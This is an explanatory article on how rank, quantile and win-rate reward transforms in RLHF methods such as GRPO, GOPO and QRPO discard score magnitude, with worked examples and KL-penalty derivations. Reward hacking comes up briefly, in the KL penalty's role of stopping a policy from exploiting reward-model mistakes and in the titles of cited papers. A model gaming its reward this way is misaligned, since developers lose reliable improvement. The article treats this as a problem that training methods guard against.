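# What rank-based reward transforms discard about reward magnitude

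## How rank transforms work and what they remove

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. Developers first collect human judgements of which of two responses is better. They use these judgements to train a second model, called a reward model, that gives a numerical score to any response to a prompt. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

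A rank transform is an optional step between scoring and training. It replaces each score with a value that depends only on the response's place in the order within one prompt. If eight responses to one prompt score between 2 and 5, and eight responses to another score between −5 and −4.9, the best response in each group gets the same top value. The transform keeps the order of the scores but discards most of the information about their magnitudes. Ranks, quantiles and win rates are all versions of this step, and they differ somewhat in what they lose. The usual way of normalizing scores already causes part of this loss, even without ranking.

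### From human comparisons to an update

Each item in a reward model's training data holds a prompt, the response that a person preferred and the response that the person rejected. The standard recipe, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) summarizes, is to maximize the likelihood of those choices. Getting a likelihood out of scores takes an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

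chance that y beats y′ = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), with σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

Here r is the score, and σ, the logistic function, converts a gap of 0 into a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 into 73% and a gap of 3 into 95%. The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 7 to every score on one prompt changes none of the predicted choices. Comparison data therefore cannot determine where zero should be. In theory, the gaps determine the odds of winning, but researchers disagree about how far to trust them in practice.

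For the second stage, Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, write the standard goal as the maximum of

average reward of the model's responses − β × KL(model ‖ reference)

The reference is a frozen copy of the language model, usually from just before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities that the trained model and the reference assign to the same response. It is the logarithm of the trained model's probability divided by the reference's, averaged over responses that the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the trained model drifts from the reference. The KL penalty discourages the model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes with text that the reference would almost never produce. The strength β converts the divergence into units of reward, so if a developer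 doubles all the rewards and leaves β unchanged, the penalty counts for half as much relative to the reward.

A popular algorithm for pursuing this goal is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues published in 2024. For each prompt it samples a group of G responses from the current model, scores them, and computes an advantage for each response, the number that sets how strongly training pushes that response up or down in probability:

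advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

This is the z-score advantage. The update then moves the model's parameters along the sum of advantage × ∇ log π(y | x) over the group, where π(y | x) is the model's probability of writing response y to prompt x. The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) points in the direction in parameter space that raises that probability fastest, so a positive advantage makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. GRPO also limits how much one step can gain by changing a response's probability, and it subtracts the KL penalty, but neither changes the advantages.

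GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so it reinforces a response only if that response scores above the mean. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, concludes that relative quality within the group drives training, rather than absolute scores. Subtracting the mean therefore removes some information about reward magnitude before any rank transform is applied.

### Ranks, quantiles and win rates

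Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, keep GRPO's sampling, its clipping and its KL penalty, and change only the advantage. They sort the group by score, give rank 1 to the best response and rank G to the worst, and set

advantage = 2 − (rank − 1) × 4/(G − 1)

The best response gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the others sit at equal steps in between. Choi and colleagues picked ±2 to match two standard deviations on the z-score scale. With groups of eight, the size in their experiments, neighbours in the order lie 4/7 apart, or about 0.57. (They report that this reaches GRPO's best validation reward in roughly half the training steps.)

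GOPO ranks a response against the others in its own group. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, or QRPO, rank it against the reference model instead. The reference quantile of a response is

Q(x, y) = share of the reference model's responses to x that score no higher than y

A response's rank is estimated by comparing its score with the scores of 1 to 20 responses to the same prompt, sampled from the reference model before training starts. The rank is the fraction of those samples that the response matches or beats, so a response that scores at least as high as 15 out of 20 gets 0.75.

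If exact ties are rare, the quantiles of the reference model's own responses are spread uniformly between 0 and 1 for every prompt and reward model. QRPO depends on this. The formula for the best possible model under the KL-penalized goal contains a normalizing constant, a sum over every response the model could write, which is impractical to compute for raw scores. For uniformly distributed rewards, the constant is β(e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt. Matrenok and colleagues can therefore train by simple regression on single responses, and this method came out at or near the top in most of their chat and coding tests. β also carries over from one task to another because the rewards always run from 0 to 1.

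Win rates can be hard or soft. A hard win rate is the fraction of rivals that a sample beats. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train image generators. A judge model compares each image with every other image in its group, and the image's reward is its number of wins divided by G − 1. These rewards are then converted to z-scores as usual. If the verdicts come from comparing scores, and no two scores tie, the method is equivalent to GOPO up to scale, since GOPO's advantage equals 4 × (win rate) − 2. *Pref-GRPO* uses a separate pairwise judge, however, which could prefer image 1 to image 2, image 2 to image 3 and image 3 to image 1, in which case no single ranking matches the win rates.

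The rivals can also come from the reference model. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, define a "calibrated reward" as the average result against reference responses, with 1 for a higher score, ½ for a tie and 0 for a lower score. Apart from the treatment of ties this is the reference quantile again. (QRPO counts a tie as a full win.)

A soft win rate replaces the yes/no verdict with a modelled probability of winning. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) takes M reference responses with scores r₁ to r_M and sets the reward for a response with score r to

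(1/M) × [σ(r − r₁) + … + σ(r − r_M)]

This is the Bradley–Terry formula used to train the reward model, so each term is the win probability implied by the model's scores.

The hard versions, unlike the soft one, are unchanged when any strictly increasing function is applied to every score on a prompt, including the scores of the reference responses. Such a function preserves the outcome of every comparison between responses, and GOPO's advantage, the reference quantile and the score-based hard win rate depend only on those outcomes. The function can differ from prompt to prompt because responses are compared only within a prompt. The training signal would therefore be the same if the reward model's scores were stretched, compressed or shifted differently on every prompt. This is useful if the stretching is an error, but less so if it reflects a real difference between prompts.

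The soft win rate changes when scores are rescaled. Multiplying all scores by ten turns a gap of 0.3, which gives a 57% chance of winning, into a gap of 3, which gives 95%. But the logistic function flattens out as gaps grow, so the soft win rate preserves little of the difference between large gaps. Gaps of 5 and 10 give 99.3% and 99.995%, which are nearly the same number for training purposes.

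The argument for discarding magnitudes is that reward models learn from comparisons and so, according to Choi and colleagues, are better at ranking two responses than at assessing absolute quality. Wang and colleagues add that a ranking is less sensitive than a score to small fluctuations and common calibration bias.

### Four prompts and three kinds of information

Suppose each group has four responses, and zero is the acceptability threshold, the absolute score below which a response should not be used. Comparison data does not determine this threshold, so assume an outside check has set it. Prompt A has one clear winner and three unacceptable responses. Prompt B is a near-tie, with scores that differ by less than the reward model's error. All the responses to prompt C are bad, and all the responses to prompt D are good.

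| Prompt | Raw scores | Minus the group mean | z-scores | GOPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one clear winner | 3.0, −1.0, −1.1, −1.2 | 3.075, −0.925, −1.025, −1.125 | 1.73, −0.52, −0.58, −0.63 | 2, 0.67, −0.67, −2 |
| B: near-tie | 1.03, 1.02, 1.01, 1.00 | 0.015, 0.005, −0.005, −0.015 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 2, 0.67, −0.67, −2 |
| C: all bad | −2, −3, −4, −5 | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 2, 0.67, −0.67, −2 |
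| D: all good | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 2, 0.67, −0.67, −2 |

GOPO's column has the same advantages for all four prompts. On prompt A, the runner-up scores −1.0, which is unacceptable and barely better than the last response, yet ranking gives it a positive advantage of 0.67 and the last response −2. Their 0.2 difference in score becomes a 2.67 difference in advantage, while the winner's 4.0 lead over the runner-up becomes only 1.33. Z-scores give all three losers about the same negative advantage and only the winner a positive one.

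B, C and D have the same z-scores, while A's are different. D is C with 7 added to every score, and B is C multiplied by 0.01 with 1.05 added. Vojnovic and Yun point out that z-scores don't change when a constant is added to every score or every score is multiplied by the same positive factor. These operations can't turn C into A, because the gaps between A's scores have different proportions.

Centring, which subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, separates B as well, because B's advantages are now a hundred times smaller than C's. C and D still look identical, and only the raw scores show that every response to C is below the line and every response to D is above it.

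These differences line up with a way of taking any group of scores apart:

score = group mean + (group standard deviation × z-score)

The mean measures the level, how good the prompt's responses are on an absolute scale. The standard deviation measures the spread, how far apart the scores are overall. Centring removes the level, and z-scoring removes the level and the spread. Z-scores keep the order of the responses and their spacing, the relative sizes of the gaps between neighbours. These gaps are in the ratio 40:1:1 in A and 1:1:1 in B, C and D. Ranks remove the level and the spread too, and also replace the spacing with equal steps, so they keep only the order.

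Choi and colleagues prove a lemma about the mean square of the advantages in a group of G responses. It is always 1 for GRPO's z-score advantages and always 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)) for GOPO's, which comes to 2.22 for groups of four and 1.71 for groups of eight. Neither value depends on the scores, so both methods lose the spread of the rewards and give a near-tie the same total weight in training as a prompt where the responses differ enormously.

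For the same reason, GOPO's advantages on B, C and D are GRPO's multiplied by 1.49. On evenly spaced prompts, the two methods push in the same direction and differ only in step size. A is therefore the only one of the four prompts where ranking loses information that z-scores would have kept. A fair comparison should count the loss on A against ranking, but not the losses on C and D.

How much information ranks discard also depends on group size. A group of G scores contains one number for the level, one for the spread and G − 2 for the spacing, so two responses have no spacing to lose. Vojnovic and Yun show that in this case the higher-scoring response gets a z-score of +1 and the other gets −1, whether the scores are 5 and −5 or 1.01 and 1.00. (If they tie exactly, both get 0.) For a developer who trains on pairs of responses, switching from z-scores to ranks discards no further information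 and only halves the step size. With three responses, ranks discard one more number than z-scores do, the position of the middle score between the other two. With eight responses, they discard six more.

Unlike the other two, level matters little to the training update. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) restates the classical argument that, as long as a response's reward depends on that response alone, subtracting the group's mean makes the update less noisy and leaves its expected direction unchanged. Adding 7 to every score on prompt C raises every possible model's average reward on that prompt by 7, so the best model stays the best. Centring therefore loses almost nothing useful if the only goal is to shift probability from worse responses to better ones. The missing level matters when a developer has to make a different kind of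 decision, such as whether any response to C deserves reinforcement at all.

Soft win rates fall between centring and ranking. If each response competes against the other three in its group, the soft win rates are:

- A: 0.98, 0.36, 0.34, 0.31
- B: 0.505, 0.502, 0.498, 0.495
- C and D: 0.85, 0.63, 0.37, 0.15

The soft win rate separates the clear winner from the rest, gives the near-tied responses similar values, and gives C and D the same values because the formula uses only reward differences. It therefore keeps the spread and some of the spacing, in compressed form, but only if the result isn't normalized. Converting B's soft win rates to z-scores returns them to 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

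### What a fixed reference adds

Ranks within a group do not reflect whether the model has improved over training. Suppose that training improves a model so much that its four responses to one prompt go from C's scores to D's. Its GOPO advantages and within-group win rates stay the same. Gao and colleagues note more generally that within-group win rates always add up to a constant, so training cannot change the group's average. That average is one half for both hard and soft win rates.

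A reference quantile does reflect the improvement, because the scores it is compared against stay fixed. Suppose the reference model wrote C's four responses and they make up the whole reference sample, so their quantiles are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. If the trained model's typical score on this prompt rises from −4 to −3, its quantile rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and at −2 it reaches 1.

The quantile reaches its maximum of 1 below the acceptability threshold, so a response that scores −1 and a response that scores 4 both have a quantile of 1, although only the second is acceptable. Matrenok and colleagues list this saturation as a limitation of their method, because the quantiles become less informative once the model has moved far beyond the reference. A larger reference sample gives finer steps below 1 but cannot extend the scale above it. With a single reference response per prompt, which they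 used for their main results on one of their two chat datasets, the estimate can only be 0 or 1.

Their remedy is to train in rounds and update the reference each time. This leaves room again for quantiles to separate the best responses, but it also restarts the scale. The new reference's responses are again spread uniformly from 0 to 1, so a quantile of 0.5 stands for a better response after the update than before it, but the quantile doesn't measure how much better. A soft win rate against the same four reference responses saturates more gradually, giving about 0.89 to the response that scores −1 and 0.999 to the one that scores 4.

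Matrenok and colleagues describe QRPO as learning from "absolute" rewards, meaning that it needs only one response and its reward. The methods they compare it with, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), need two responses to the same prompt and learn from the contrast between them. That can go wrong when both responses are better than anything the model currently writes, because the method may still make one of them less likely. QRPO does not keep the reward's level, however, because it converts the raw score to a quantile before learning from it.

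At the start of training, QRPO with β = 0.1 raises the probability of a response only if its quantile is above about 0.77, and this cutoff is the same for every prompt. If the four responses to each prompt are again the reference sample, the response that scores −2 on prompt C has a quantile of 1 and becomes more likely, while the response that scores 4 on prompt D has a quantile of 0.75 and becomes less likely.

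## How the trained model changes when score gaps are dropped

The formula for the best possible model under the KL-penalized objective implies that every prompt has the same cutoff. It also gives how far training to completion would move the model on each prompt.

### The best model under a KL penalty

For a prompt x, the model with the highest average reward minus β times the KL divergence is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) ÷ Z(x)

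Here π_ref is the reference model. Z(x) is the normalizing constant, the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other model does better, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the goal. For any model π, the goal then equals

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π is π*.

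This reweighting of the reference model is called an exponential tilt. If one response scores d higher than another, the tilt multiplies its odds against the other by exp(d/β).

A developer could also set a limit on the divergence instead of charging for it. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) includes a proof that the best model is again an exponential tilt, with β chosen so that the model uses up the whole allowance. The divergence itself is

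KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = (average reward under π*)/β − log Z(x)

which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives with λ in place of 1/β.

### Quantile rewards move every prompt equally far

When the reference quantile Q replaces r, Z becomes the average of exp(Q/β). Q is uniform between 0 and 1 when ties are rare, so Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1) on every prompt.

At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203. The tilt multiplies the probability of a response at the top of the reference distribution by 10, at the 90th percentile by 3.7 and at the median by 0.07. The average quantile rises from 0.5 under the reference model to 0.90 under the trained model, and the KL divergence between them is 9.00 − 7.70 = 1.30 nats (units based on natural logarithms). For small β the divergence is close to log(1/β) − 1, so dividing β by 10 adds about 2.3 nats on every prompt.

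None of these numbers depends on the prompt. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds the same property in a wider family of training objectives, which reward the best of k attempts. The optimal model still reweights each response by a factor that depends only on the response's quantile, and k = 1 gives the plain exponential tilt.

Suppose that the four responses to each example prompt are the only ones the reference model writes, each with probability 25%. With raw scores and β = 1, the optimal model writes the best response 95% of the time on prompt A (one clear winner), 64% on C and D (evenly spaced) and 25.4% on B (the near-tie). With quantile rewards and β = 0.1, it writes the best response 92% of the time on all four prompts, including B, where the best response leads by only 0.01 in raw score.

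Frequent ties break this uniformity. Suppose the reward is 1 for code that passes its tests and 0 for code that fails, and the reference model passes with probability p. Under QRPO's definition a pass has quantile 1 and a failure has quantile 1 − p, so the gap between them is p. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of passing by e, or 2.7, when p = 0.1, and by about 8,100 when p = 0.9. The prompts with the rarest successes therefore get the weakest push. Counting a tie as half a win makes the gap ½ for every p. (Matrenok and colleagues use the share of tests passed in their coding experiment, partly to keep the reward close to continuous. For rewards with only a few possible values they recommend estimating the distribution directly.)

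### Raw scores put the movement where the spread is

Suppose instead that the reference model's raw scores on a prompt follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Tilting by exp(r/β) moves the mean up by σ²/β and leaves the standard deviation alone. The normalizing constant is exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the formula for the divergence then gives

KL = σ²/(2β²)

A prompt with ten times the spread therefore gets a hundred times the divergence. Together, the two results imply that the gain in average reward is σ × √(2 × KL). No other model with the same divergence gains more on that prompt.

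With quantile rewards at β = 0.1, two prompts use about 2.6 nats of KL divergence in total. If the standard deviation of the raw scores is σ = 1 on one prompt and σ = 0.1 on the other, raw-score rewards use the same total when β is about 0.44.

| Method | Nats (σ = 1) | Gain (σ = 1) | Nats (σ = 0.1) | Gain (σ = 0.1) | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 2.58 | 2.27 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.29 |
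| Equal split, best possible tilt | 1.30 | 1.61 | 1.30 | 0.16 | 1.78 |
| Equal split, quantile tilt | 1.30 | 1.50 | 1.30 | 0.15 | 1.65 |

(Each figure is rounded separately.)

Training on raw scores puts nearly all the divergence on the first prompt, up to the point where a little more would add the same reward on either prompt, 0.44 units per nat. Under the equal split, a little more divergence would add 0.62 units per nat on the first prompt and 0.06 on the second, so moving some from the second to the first would raise the total reward.

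Most of the loss isn't specific to ranking. Dividing each prompt's scores by their standard deviation also gives both prompts 1.30 nats and a total of 1.78. So of the 0.64 units that quantiles lose here, 0.52 come from dropping the spread, which z-scores drop too, and about 0.12 come from replacing Gaussian spacing with uniform spacing. (GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the current group, so this calculation is an idealization of it.)

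All of this assumes that a unit of reward is worth the same on both prompts. If the reward model compresses its scores on the second prompt, and the responses there actually differ as much as on the first, then the true gains on the second prompt are ten times the measured gains. Using raw scores would then gain 2.27 + 0.23 = 2.50 true units, and using the quantile tilt would gain 3.01. Which case is closer to reality depends on how people weigh a gain on one prompt against a gain on another.

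### Reshaping the quantile

Matrenok and colleagues also allow a function f to be applied to the quantile Q, which makes the reward f(Q). The normalizing constant is then the integral of exp(f(t)/β) from 0 to 1, which a developer can compute once for all prompts. The choice of f changes the shape of the tilt. If f is the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution function, for instance, the rewards become Gaussian again. With β adjusted to keep 1.30 nats per prompt, the total in the example then rises from 1.65 to 1.78.

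It can't rise to 2.29, because f is the same for both prompts and so still gives them equal divergence. Reaching 2.29 would require multiplying f by 1 on the first prompt and by 0.1 on the second. Those two numbers can't be computed from the quantiles, so the developer would need the raw scores. A shared f also can't restore each prompt's spacing, because it assigns one fixed reward to the 75th percentile, whether the response there is nearly as good as the best one or, as on prompt A, four units worse.

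When β is small, even the choice of f matters little. The optimal model then concentrates on responses with quantiles close to 1, and over such a short range any smooth curve is nearly a straight line. Only the slope at 1 still matters, and adjusting β can compensate for it. For example, t² is twice as steep as t at t = 1, so it needs twice the β. Matrenok and colleagues prove that, after this adjustment, the divergence between the optimal models for two such functions shrinks at least in proportion to β. Their proof covers smooth, strictly increasing functions that are finite and have a nonzero slope at 1. It doesn't cover the inverse Gaussian function, which grows without limit as t approaches 1.

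Taking the logarithm of the quantile reward Q connects it to best-of-N sampling, which involves no training and simply returns the highest-scoring of N responses drawn from the reference model. All N responses fall below quantile q with probability q^N, so best-of-N multiplies the probability of a response at quantile q by N × q^(N−1). This is the exponential tilt for the reward log Q when N = 1/β + 1. Log Q and Q have the same slope at Q = 1, so Matrenok and colleagues interpret QRPO's optimal model as an approximation of best-of-N, with N = 11 at β = 0.1. The match is rough at that β, where best-of-11 multiplies the probability of a top response by 11 and of a median response by 0.01, while QRPO multiplies them by 10 and 0.07.

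Best-of-N also moves the model equally far from the reference on every prompt. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that, on every prompt, its win rate against the reference model is n/(n + 1) and its divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The paper also shows that this win rate is within one percentage point of the best possible for that divergence. Best-of-9, for example, wins 90% of the time at 1.31 nats, practically the same as the quantile optimum at β = 0.1. These constants again assume that ties are rare. If a prompt has only two responses and both are equally likely, always choosing the better one gives a 75% win rate at log 2, or 0.69 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) reports the same limits for one of its examples.

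The functions are equivalent only when the model is fully trained. In preliminary experiments, Matrenok and colleagues found that log Q did slightly worse than plain Q. They attribute such differences to the path training takes, since real training rarely reaches the optimum.

Training in rounds can also change the model more on near-tied prompts, where responses have almost equal rewards, than β suggests. Matrenok and colleagues show that if the rewards stay fixed, N rounds at strength β, with the reference updated after each round, lead to the same model as one round at β/N. But if the developer recomputes the quantiles against each new reference, two rounds at β = 0.1 multiply the probability of a top response by 10 × 10 = 100, while one round at β = 0.05 multiplies it by 20. Near-tied prompts are affected as much as any other, because each new ranking spreads the tiny reward differences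 over the full scale again.

### What the order alone guarantees

A reward that orders responses correctly is enough to improve the model on each prompt. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call a reward rank-preserving if it gives the better of two responses, as judged by true reward, the higher value. They prove that the optimal model under any such reward has a higher average true reward than the reference model, for every β. The theorem assumes that the set of responses is finite, that the reference model can produce all of them, and that at least two differ in true reward.

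To see why, let R be the true reward of a response drawn from the reference model, and let W = π*(y)/π_ref(y) be the factor by which training changes its probability. The average of W under the reference is 1, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. Weighting each response by W turns an average under the reference into an average under the trained model, so

true average after training − true average before = average of R × W − average of R = Cov(R, W)

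The covariance of R and W is half the average of (R − R′)(W − W′) over two independent draws. W = exp(r/β)/Z increases with the training reward r, which ranks draws in the same order as the true reward R. So when two draws differ in true reward, R − R′ and W − W′ have the same sign and their product is positive. When the true rewards are equal, the product is zero. Nishimori and colleagues use this covariance argument for direct preference methods and a longer argument for the KL-penalized objective, but the covariance argument works for both.

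Exact quantiles meet the condition if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Quantiles estimated from a few reference responses may fail to meet it, because a better and a worse response can get the same value. Such ties can shrink the covariance to zero but can't make it negative.

The theorem doesn't say how large the improvement will be, since that depends on the gaps in R. If the scores of the four example prompts are the true rewards, quantile training at β = 0.1 raises the average by 2.75 on prompt A, by 1.41 on C and D and by 0.014 on B. The model moves the same distance on all four, about 1.08 nats. (It is less than 1.30 because each prompt has only four possible responses.)

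The theorem also concerns one prompt at a time, but a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model can learn to write either long or short answers but can't vary the length by prompt. The long answer's true reward is 0.1 higher than the short answer's on nine prompts out of ten and 5 lower on the tenth. The reference model writes each kind half the time. Long answers have quantiles of 1 on nine prompts and 0.5 on the tenth, an average of 0.95, while short answers average 0.55. At β = 0.1, the optimal model writes long answers about 98% of the time, and its true average reward is about 0.2 lower than the reference model's, even though the quantile reward ranks the two answers correctly on every prompt.

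Z-scores would fail the same way here, because with only two possible responses they contain no more information than ranks. Centred scores would favour short answers. Real models can usually tell prompts apart better than this, so the example shows that the guarantee can fail, not how often it does.

### Win rate and expected reward

The long-answer model beats the short-answer model on 90% of prompts, but its average reward is lower. It wins by 0.1 on those prompts and loses by 5 on the other 10%, so the average difference is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 5 = −0.41. The win rate doesn't show this because every loss counts the same, however bad the answer is.

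Training on quantiles amounts to training for win rate. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that a model's win rate against the reference model equals the average quantile of its responses, with ties counted as half. They also argue that win rate is usually a better target than numerical reward. When people give only pairwise judgements, no one observes a true numerical reward, and Sriraman and Block question whether one exists beyond the ordering. Win rate also matches how developers commonly evaluate chat models, which is to ask a judge whether a new answer beats a stored one.

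Which methods look good depends on whether the target is expected reward or win rate. Earlier theoretical work measured expected reward and found best-of-N suboptimal. Sriraman and Block show that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for win rate, provided that the reward model gets few pairwise comparisons wrong.

The two measures can also disagree in practice. Matrenok and colleagues trained a Llama model on one of their two chat datasets, once with QRPO and once with a rival method, SimPO. The QRPO version won 65.6% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses a language model as its judge, while the SimPO version won 39.2%. Yet the SimPO version had a slightly higher average reward (0.1539 versus 0.1504). This evidence is limited because the benchmark's judge is not the reward model that produced the averages, and because QRPO comes out ahead when the rewards are corrected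 for answer length.

Sriraman and Block also prove that accurate pairwise comparisons don't limit the loss in expected reward. Suppose a reward model gives the same top score to 10% of the reference model's responses, and a tenth of those, 1% of the total, are worthless. The other top-scoring responses each have a true value of V, and all lower-scoring responses are worth nothing. The reward model's pairwise error is just under 1%. But a method that relies on its scores can't tell the worthless top-scoring responses from the good ones, so in the worst case it picks the worthless ones at least a tenth of the time and loses at least V/10 on average. The pairwise error is the same whether V is 10 or 10,000. The proof requires rewards without an upper bound. If the true rewards have a known range, the loss can't exceed it.

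## Choosing between prompts, and whether score gaps can be trusted

Training can protect against losing a large V only if the data contains evidence that V is large. Most reward models are trained only on comparisons, so the harm from discarding score gaps depends on how much about the size of those gaps can be inferred from comparisons.

### What comparisons reveal about a gap

If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the better of two responses wins a share p of many repeated comparisons, its lead in score must be log(p/(1 − p)). A share of 75% gives a lead of 1.1, 99% gives 4.6 and 99.9% gives 6.9. Leads also add up, so in an example from *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025), where A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C about 78% of the time. In principle, then, comparisons determine the spread and spacing of a prompt's scores and leave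 only their level open.

Large gaps are hard to estimate. To distinguish a lead of 6.9 from one of 4.6, a developer has to distinguish one loss in a thousand from one in a hundred. Sriraman and Block note that the number of comparisons a Bradley–Terry fit needs grows exponentially with the largest reward. Yet preference datasets typically hold a single comparison for each pair of responses (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025, *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*), which can't show how often one response beats the other. The reward model has to generalize from similar-looking pairs, so the lead it assigns to a pair is an estimate for pairs of that kind.

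Whitfill and Slocum also argue that choice frequency measures the wrong thing. For example, two responses might differ only in an obvious spelling error, while in another pair, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. People will pick the better response nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so Bradley–Terry gives both pairs the same large gap. The gap reflects how reliably people pick the better response. That can track importance when people are careless about trivial differences, but they will rarely miss an obvious spelling error, even though it is trivial.

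Finer labels don't necessarily solve this. Annotators for Meta's Llama 3 could mark a response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. Meta then merged the top two levels and discarded the rest, according to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Liu and colleagues propose keeping such labels and telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response, which corresponds to a lead of 1.1 in a Bradley–Terry fit. Their reward models picked the better response more accurately with finer labels, on both familiar and unfamiliar data. But labels defined this way still measure how many people agree, so a spelling fix that everyone would choose gets the strongest label.

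### Why order cannot settle trade-offs

Whitfill and Slocum start from a developer's preferences over whole models. If these preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), then some reward r exists such that the developer prefers whichever model has the higher total

sum over prompts x and responses y of π(y | x) × r(x, y)

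The result comes from the theory of choice under uncertainty, with prompts treated as possible states of the world. The reward r has to reflect both how good a response is and how much its prompt matters to the developer.

Their impossibility theorem is about algorithms that learn only which of two responses is better on each prompt. They prove that no such algorithm can pick the developer's favourite model from every possible set of available models, however many comparisons it gets.

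The proof uses two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to the first prompt and model 2 to the second. Two developers can agree about every response but weigh the prompts differently, so that one prefers model 1 overall and the other prefers model 2. Their comparison data is identical, so the algorithm returns the same model for both, and one of them gets the wrong model. In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, model A corrects a medical error, worth 100 units, and model B improves the responses to two other prompts by 0.2 units each. Model B wins on two of the three prompts, although model A is better by 99.6 units overall.

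The developers in the proof agree on the order of responses and have the same preferences over gambles, such as whether a guaranteed second-best response is better than a coin flip between the best and the worst. Those preferences fix the spacing of each prompt's rewards. The developers differ only in how much weight they give one prompt against another, so even an algorithm that knew every prompt's spacing perfectly would fail.

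A companion result gives the exact condition for two rewards, r₁ and r₂, to express the same preferences over models:

r₁(x, y) = a × r₂(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0

The offset b can vary by prompt, but the multiplier a must be the same for every prompt. Like adding 7 to every score on prompt C, the offset doesn't affect how models rank because it shifts every model's total equally. To prove the converse, that two rewards which always rank models alike must be related in this way, Whitfill and Slocum use the fact that mixing two models mixes their totals in the same proportions. If two totals both have this property and always rank models alike, they must be related by a straight line with slope a.

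Centring meets the condition because it changes only the offsets. Z-scores use a different multiplier on each prompt, so they violate it unless all prompts have the same spread. Ranks violate it for the same reason, and they also distort the spacing between rewards within each prompt.

The example prompts show how much this can matter. Suppose the raw scores are correct and a model can make only one of two improvements. It can move from the runner-up to the clear winner on prompt A, or from the worst response to the best on prompt B, where the scores are nearly tied.

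| Measure | Gain on A | Gain on B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw or centred scores | 4.00 | 0.03 |
| z-scores | 2.25 | 2.68 |
| GOPO advantages | 1.33 | 4.00 |

The wrong improvement already comes out slightly ahead with z-scores, and it comes out ahead three to one with ranks. Most of the error again comes from discarding the spread of the rewards, and ranking adds to it by also discarding the spacing between them.

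The theorem matters only because a model can't give its best response to every prompt at once, whether because its KL budget is limited or because all prompts share the same parameters. To show that such trade-offs occur, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that 27% had a higher loss than at the start, even though the average loss fell. This suggests trade-offs, but overfitting or mislabelled pairs can also raise the loss on held-out examples.

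The theorem also assumes that each label records exactly which response is better. It therefore doesn't refute a developer who believes that people choose at random in the way Bradley–Terry describes, and that how often they choose each response shows how much they care. Whitfill and Slocum have to rely on the spelling example and their data to answer that developer.

### Asking people how much an improvement is worth

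Whitfill and Slocum instead collected the missing information directly, by asking labelers for their willingness to pay, meaning the most they would hypothetically be happy to spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. Money gives a common scale across prompts, since $5 is worth five times as much as $1, assuming the value of money to the labeler doesn't change over the range in question. Five labelers gave more than 25,000 such judgments on conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation to put generous and stingy labelers on the same scale.

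The labelers reported that naming an amount took 6–10% longer than choosing a response. Some of the results look sensible. A proper answer about data structures received a high value, 6.34, over a response that was just a spreadsheet error message, and the more formal of two accurate answers about the nuclear family received a low value, 0.13. But the data is quite noisy, since the labelers' judgments matched only about 67% of the time on a small separate set.

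Whitfill and Slocum then trained one model on the amounts and one on the choices alone, and used each to predict the amounts on held-out pairs. The squared error was 55.92% lower for the model trained on amounts. They conclude that the amounts contain real information that Bradley–Terry doesn't recover. This comparison favors the model trained on amounts, though, because only that model was trained to minimize squared error. A model that learned only to predict small gaps could also beat one that predicts large gaps with too much confidence. They also argue against Bradley–Terry because the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution. But Bradley–Terry assumes logistic noise in the choice between two given responses, and doesn't predict how gaps vary from one pair to the next.

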